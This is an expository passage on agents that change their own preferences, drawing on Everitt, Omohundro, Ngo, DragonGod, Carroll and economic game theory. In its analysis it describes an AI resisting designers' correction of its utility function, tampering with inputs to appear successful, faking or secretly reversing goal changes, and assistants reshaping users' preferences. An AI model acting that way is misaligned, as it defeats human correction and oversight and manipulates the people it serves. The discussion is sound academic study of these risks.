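Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. They show that if the realistic agent starts with the best policy by its original utility function, any policy it later adopts will also be optimal by that function, at least in the situations it actually reaches. Its designers therefore don't have to forbid self-modification, so it can still rewrite its code to run faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one optimal policy doesn't modify itself, which is also true of the ignorant agent.

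The hedonistic agent adds up utility moment by moment, a rule under which Pettigrew's Aneri would join the police. The realistic agent is a sophisticated chooser that can change its own tastes.

A realistic agent can still be unsafe. Everitt and colleagues point out that the chess program might tamper with the board so that it seems to be winning. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learned more, the agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

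The proof also assumes that the changes the agent makes to itself don't affect what it observes. This assumption, which Everitt and colleagues call mainly technical, fails whenever someone else can see the agent's utility function and responds to it.

### Learning to hate a low offer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum, here 10 units in whole numbers. They split the sum as proposed if the responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise. A responder who cares only about how many units they get will accept 1 rather than 0, so a proposer who knows this offers 1 and keeps 9.

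Suppose the responder can change its utility function so that accepting less than 4 feels as bad as losing 5 units. Accepting 3 is now worth 3 − 5 = −2, which is worse than refusing. A proposer who sees the change will offer 4 and keep 6, because any lower offer would leave both with nothing. Without ever having to refuse an offer, the responder gets 4 instead of 1, a gain of 3 by its *original* utility function.

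It may seem that the responder could get the same result by keeping its old function and just behaving as though it hated low offers. Miller and colleagues consider this objection. If one way of behaving does better than another by the old function, an agent with the old function should be able to adopt it. The answer is that the better behaviour includes changing the function. A responder that still cares only about units will accept 3 if the offer comes, and the proposer knows it. (A resolute responder could refuse, but it would then need a proposer who believed in its resolve.)

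Omohundro had allowed for this in a passage that Miller and colleagues quote. He says an agent might add a term to its utility function that encourages costly revenge, then reveal the change to deter an attack. He lists two other exceptions: an agent that cares what form its utility function takes, and one that needs substantial resources to store it.

If the responder were certain that the proposer cared only about units, it should come to hate any offer below 9, not just those below 4. But proposers may have changed themselves too. If half of them would rather have nothing than keep less than 5, a responder that insists on 9 gets 4.5 on average, while one that insists on 5 gets 5. Miller and colleagues describe two agents who must split $100 and have each made it unbearable to get less than 80% of it. They get nothing, like the AI systems that both lock in a demand for 60% of a resource.

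### Anger and hired managers

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that human emotions already serve as commitments of this kind. In one of his examples, Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. Jones could recover it by going to court, but he would lose $300 in earnings. Smith will take the briefcase if he thinks Jones cares only about money, but not if he knows Jones would be angry enough to sue at any cost. In that case Jones keeps the briefcase and loses no earnings. Guilt can likewise make promises more credible, because people are more willing to trust someone who would feel bad about cheating them.

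Frank thought these emotions help the people who have them, partly because they show in the face and voice, where most people can't easily fake them. He didn't assume people choose to have them. His theory explains how an emotion with drawbacks could still benefit someone, but it doesn't show that a person without the emotion would decide to acquire it.

Someone who can't change her own preferences can hire a person with different ones. Economists call this *strategic delegation*, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd analysed it in 1987 for owners who hire managers. Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, the price is 18 minus their total output, and each unit costs 6 to make. If both maximise profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now one owner hires a manager and bases his pay half on profit and half on revenue. The manager therefore acts as if each unit costs only 3 and produces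 more. The rival sees the contract and produces less. The first firm makes 6 units and earns 18, while the rival makes 3 and earns 9.

The owner's gain comes entirely from the rival's response. If the rival doesn't know about the contract, it still makes 4 units, the manager makes 5.5, and the owner earns 13.75, less than without the contract. If both owners can use such contracts, each chooses one that makes its manager aggressive. The firms then make 4.8 units each and earn about 11.5, so both owners would have been better off without the option.

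### Who can see the change

In the ultimatum game, suppose the proposer notices the responder's new preference with probability q and otherwise offers 1, which the responder now refuses. Changing is worth 4q on average, compared with 1 for staying the same, so the responder benefits from changing only if q is above 1/4.

*Evolution of Preferences* (2007), by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, models people who act on their preferences, which spread according to the material payoffs they bring. If people can see one another's preferences, outcomes that waste material payoffs don't last. If they can't, the only outcomes that can last are those that would also be equilibria among people who cared only about material payoffs.

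The earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects) shows why. Suppose a few newcomers in a population of defectors cooperate only when they recognise each other. They get 1 against defectors, like everybody else, but 3 against each other, so their type spreads. If they can't recognise each other, a newcomer who cooperates will almost always meet a defector and get 0.

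Recognition doesn't have to be common. If each newcomer recognises another only 10% of the time, two newcomers who meet average

0.01 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.29,

which is still more than 1. But it does have to be reliable when it happens. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that if the signal tells people almost nothing, strict equilibria such as mutual defection remain stable however often the signal appears. Suppose 51% of newcomers and 49% of defectors show some sign. Newcomers who cooperate with anyone showing it will give up their payoff of 1 against nearly half the population, and will rarely meet one another.

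An agent would therefore like others to believe that it has changed, whether or not it has. In the ultimatum game, a responder who fakes the change gets 4 if the proposer believes it, and can still accept 1 if the proposer doesn't. If the proposer believes a fake with probability r, faking is worth 4r + (1 − r) = 1 + 3r. A genuine change, believed with probability q, is worth 4q. If both are equally convincing, the fake is at least as good. An agent therefore has a reason to change only if a genuine change is enough easier to believe that 4q > 1 + 3r.

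Miller and colleagues expect AI systems to work on making their changes verifiable, for instance by simplifying their code so that others can read their goals in it. But an agent might hide a program that later restores its old utility function. After the change, it won't want the old function back, so it will have to search itself for anything it hid earlier. The ability to change also weakens reputation. An agent that breaks a promise can regain people's trust by visibly giving itself a dislike of breaking promises, so it has less to lose by cheating the first time.

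Visible honesty can also be a disadvantage. In another of their examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is weak will destroy it, one who knows it is strong will leave, and one who isn't sure will raid the fields. If the agent has made itself unable to lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. Suppose the agent loses 10 if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided. The honest agent then loses 5 on average, while an agent that everybody knows might lie loses only 2, because the attacker remains unsure and raids the fields.

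### A series of changes

A series of changes to an agent's utility function may lead to an outcome that the original function ranks last, even if each change is an improvement by the function the agent has at the time. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that allies with a thumbtack maximiser. To make the alliance binding, both change their utility functions to value the two products equally. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and that threatens war unless they adopt its tastes.

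For example, the first agent might make 10 paperclips alone. The alliance would make 20 paperclips and 20 thumbtacks, so the first change is a gain by the agent's original utility function. War would leave 5 of each, which the agent now values at 5. Giving in would mean 40 thumbtacks and no paperclips, which it values at 20, so it gives in and ends up hating paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted.

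The agent could have protected itself by making the first change on the condition that it would never accept a later change that was bad by its original utility function. But the thumbtack maximiser would then have had less reason to trust a partner that could still reject changes based on its old goal.

### Changing before a merger

Members of a coalition have a similar reason to alter themselves before they join. In the earlier holiday example, Alice got the beach instead of the lake by claiming that the lake was worth only 0.2 to her. A commenter on Ngo's proposal suggested preventing such lies by having the two agents jointly supervise the construction of a successor, so that each could verify which utility function was going into it.

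Ngo replied that an agent could start with a lie and then make it true. If Alice really comes to value the lake at 0.2, an inspection will find nothing wrong, and they will go to the beach, which gives her 1 instead of 0.8 by her original utilities. If Bob protects himself by changing his utilities so that the beach is as bad as staying at home, the beach and the city tie at 1. By their original utilities, a coin toss between them is worth 0.5 to Alice and 0.55 to Bob, less than the 0.8 and 0.6 they would have got at the lake.

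The commenter proposed basing the merger on what each agent wanted before it had a reason to change, using records of how its developers trained it. Ngo doubted that this would work between equally capable agents, since an agent able to investigate another's past would face one equally able to disguise it. Even accurate records might not show whether a change was strategic or sincere. The proposal also requires utility functions that someone can read off and combine, which a neural network may not have.

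Changing one's own preferences is a more serious problem for coalitions than lying about them. Procedures that reward truthful reporting take each member's present preferences as given, so they don't remove the incentive to acquire different ones before reporting.

### Choosing a worldview

An agent may also change its values because it expects to be happier with new ones, even if nobody else notices. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) models people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A person's *mindset flexibility* determines how much weight she gives to her current worldview and how much to the one she expects to have.

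Suppose a graduate can join a bank or an orchestra. Her worldview is a number α between 0 and 1 that measures how much she values money over art. The bank is worth 10α to her and the orchestra 8(1 − α). At present α is 0.3, so the bank is worth 3 and the orchestra 5.6. She can adopt any worldview she likes, and will then take the job that is worth more to her under it.

| Worldview she adopts | Job | Value by her present worldview | Value by her new worldview | Equal weights | Weight of 0.2 on the present |
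|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only art matters | Orchestra | 5.6 | 8 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| No change | Orchestra | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Only money matters | Bank | 3 | 10 | 6.5 | 8.6 |

With equal weights, she becomes a pure artist. If she is more flexible and gives her present worldview a weight below about 0.43, she becomes a banker who cares only about money. Bernheim and colleagues prove in an appendix that this kind of choice leads to an extreme. Once she knows which job she will take, becoming more devoted to it pleases her future self, and her present self doesn't object because it judges only the job.

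Everitt's realistic agent is at one end of this scale, giving all the weight to its present utility function, and his hedonistic agent is at the other, giving all the weight to its future one. Most people are probably somewhere in between. They wouldn't take a pill that made them enjoy whatever happened to them, but they do try to like their jobs. The formula is Pettigrew's weighted sum for two selves, used here to predict choices rather than recommend them. It exaggerates how freely people can choose what to value.

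### Would a mind with malleable values fix them?

Omohundro's argument starts from an agent that already has a definite goal. In the online essay *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, DragonGod doubts that intelligent systems in the real world have one. Evolution and machine learning reinforce whatever worked in past situations. DragonGod argues that this produces values that influence decisions differently in different contexts, rather than one fixed utility function. For example, friendship and play probably spread because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but people value them for their own sake.

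In the discussion below the essay, DragonGod adds that a system with such values wouldn't turn itself into an expected-utility maximiser, because it would lose too much of what it currently cares about.

This second step is Omohundro's argument applied to a different kind of agent. If the argument gives an agent a reason to preserve a simple goal, it also gives an agent a reason to preserve a complicated set of values. But those values are less protected when they depend on context. The diner with two interests might refuse a pill that would remove her love of dessert if it were offered at dinner, but take it the next morning.

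One commenter replied that agents will tend to resolve conflicts among the values they care about most without becoming maximisers in every part of their lives. That seems a reasonable middle position, since people who give up smoking to protect their health become a little more consistent without adopting a single goal.

Another commenter objected that such a mind could leave itself unchanged and build a separate machine that maximises expected utility. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a capable maximiser deliberately. The commenter thought this might change within years, since one can always put a mind inside a loop that evaluates plans against a fixed goal. If so, the argument is little help in predicting which agents will end up with the most influence, even if it is right about what minds with malleable values want for themselves.

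Competition could also push agents to change their goals. If maximisers find it easier to merge, other agents may simplify their own goals to join a winning coalition, perhaps before they understand what they want. Ngo replied that few existing agents would like their goals simplified, so they have a common interest in agreeing not to compete that way.

DragonGod calls the essay low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on whether AI systems become more coherent with longer training. Without such evidence, the premise about how values form remains a hypothesis.

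### When an AI changes someone else's preferences

An AI system's actions can also alter the preferences of the person it serves, and Carroll and colleagues ask what the system should do in that case. In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant learned to maximise her future satisfaction, the easiest way may be to soothe her worries about her health. She would then end up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

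An assistant that scores each moment by the preferences Alice has at that moment has the same fault as the hedonistic agent, except that it changes her utility function instead of its own. Scoring everything by her initial preferences, as a realistic agent does, avoids this fault, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can cause another, which they call *reward lock-in*. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him permanently. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned Charlie's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought might keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

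They define a problem as *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every utility function the person might come to have. Changing only the story in the conspiracy example, while keeping all the numbers, may make the influence seem desirable. In a harder example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he doesn't expect it to make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to pursue this ambition, but he would dislike the life if he became a poet.

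Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences an assistant should serve, including one that permits influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. They find that every rule either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. Under some of the cautious rules, the assistant must do nothing in many situations. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help friends whose preferences are changing without a theory of how to do it.
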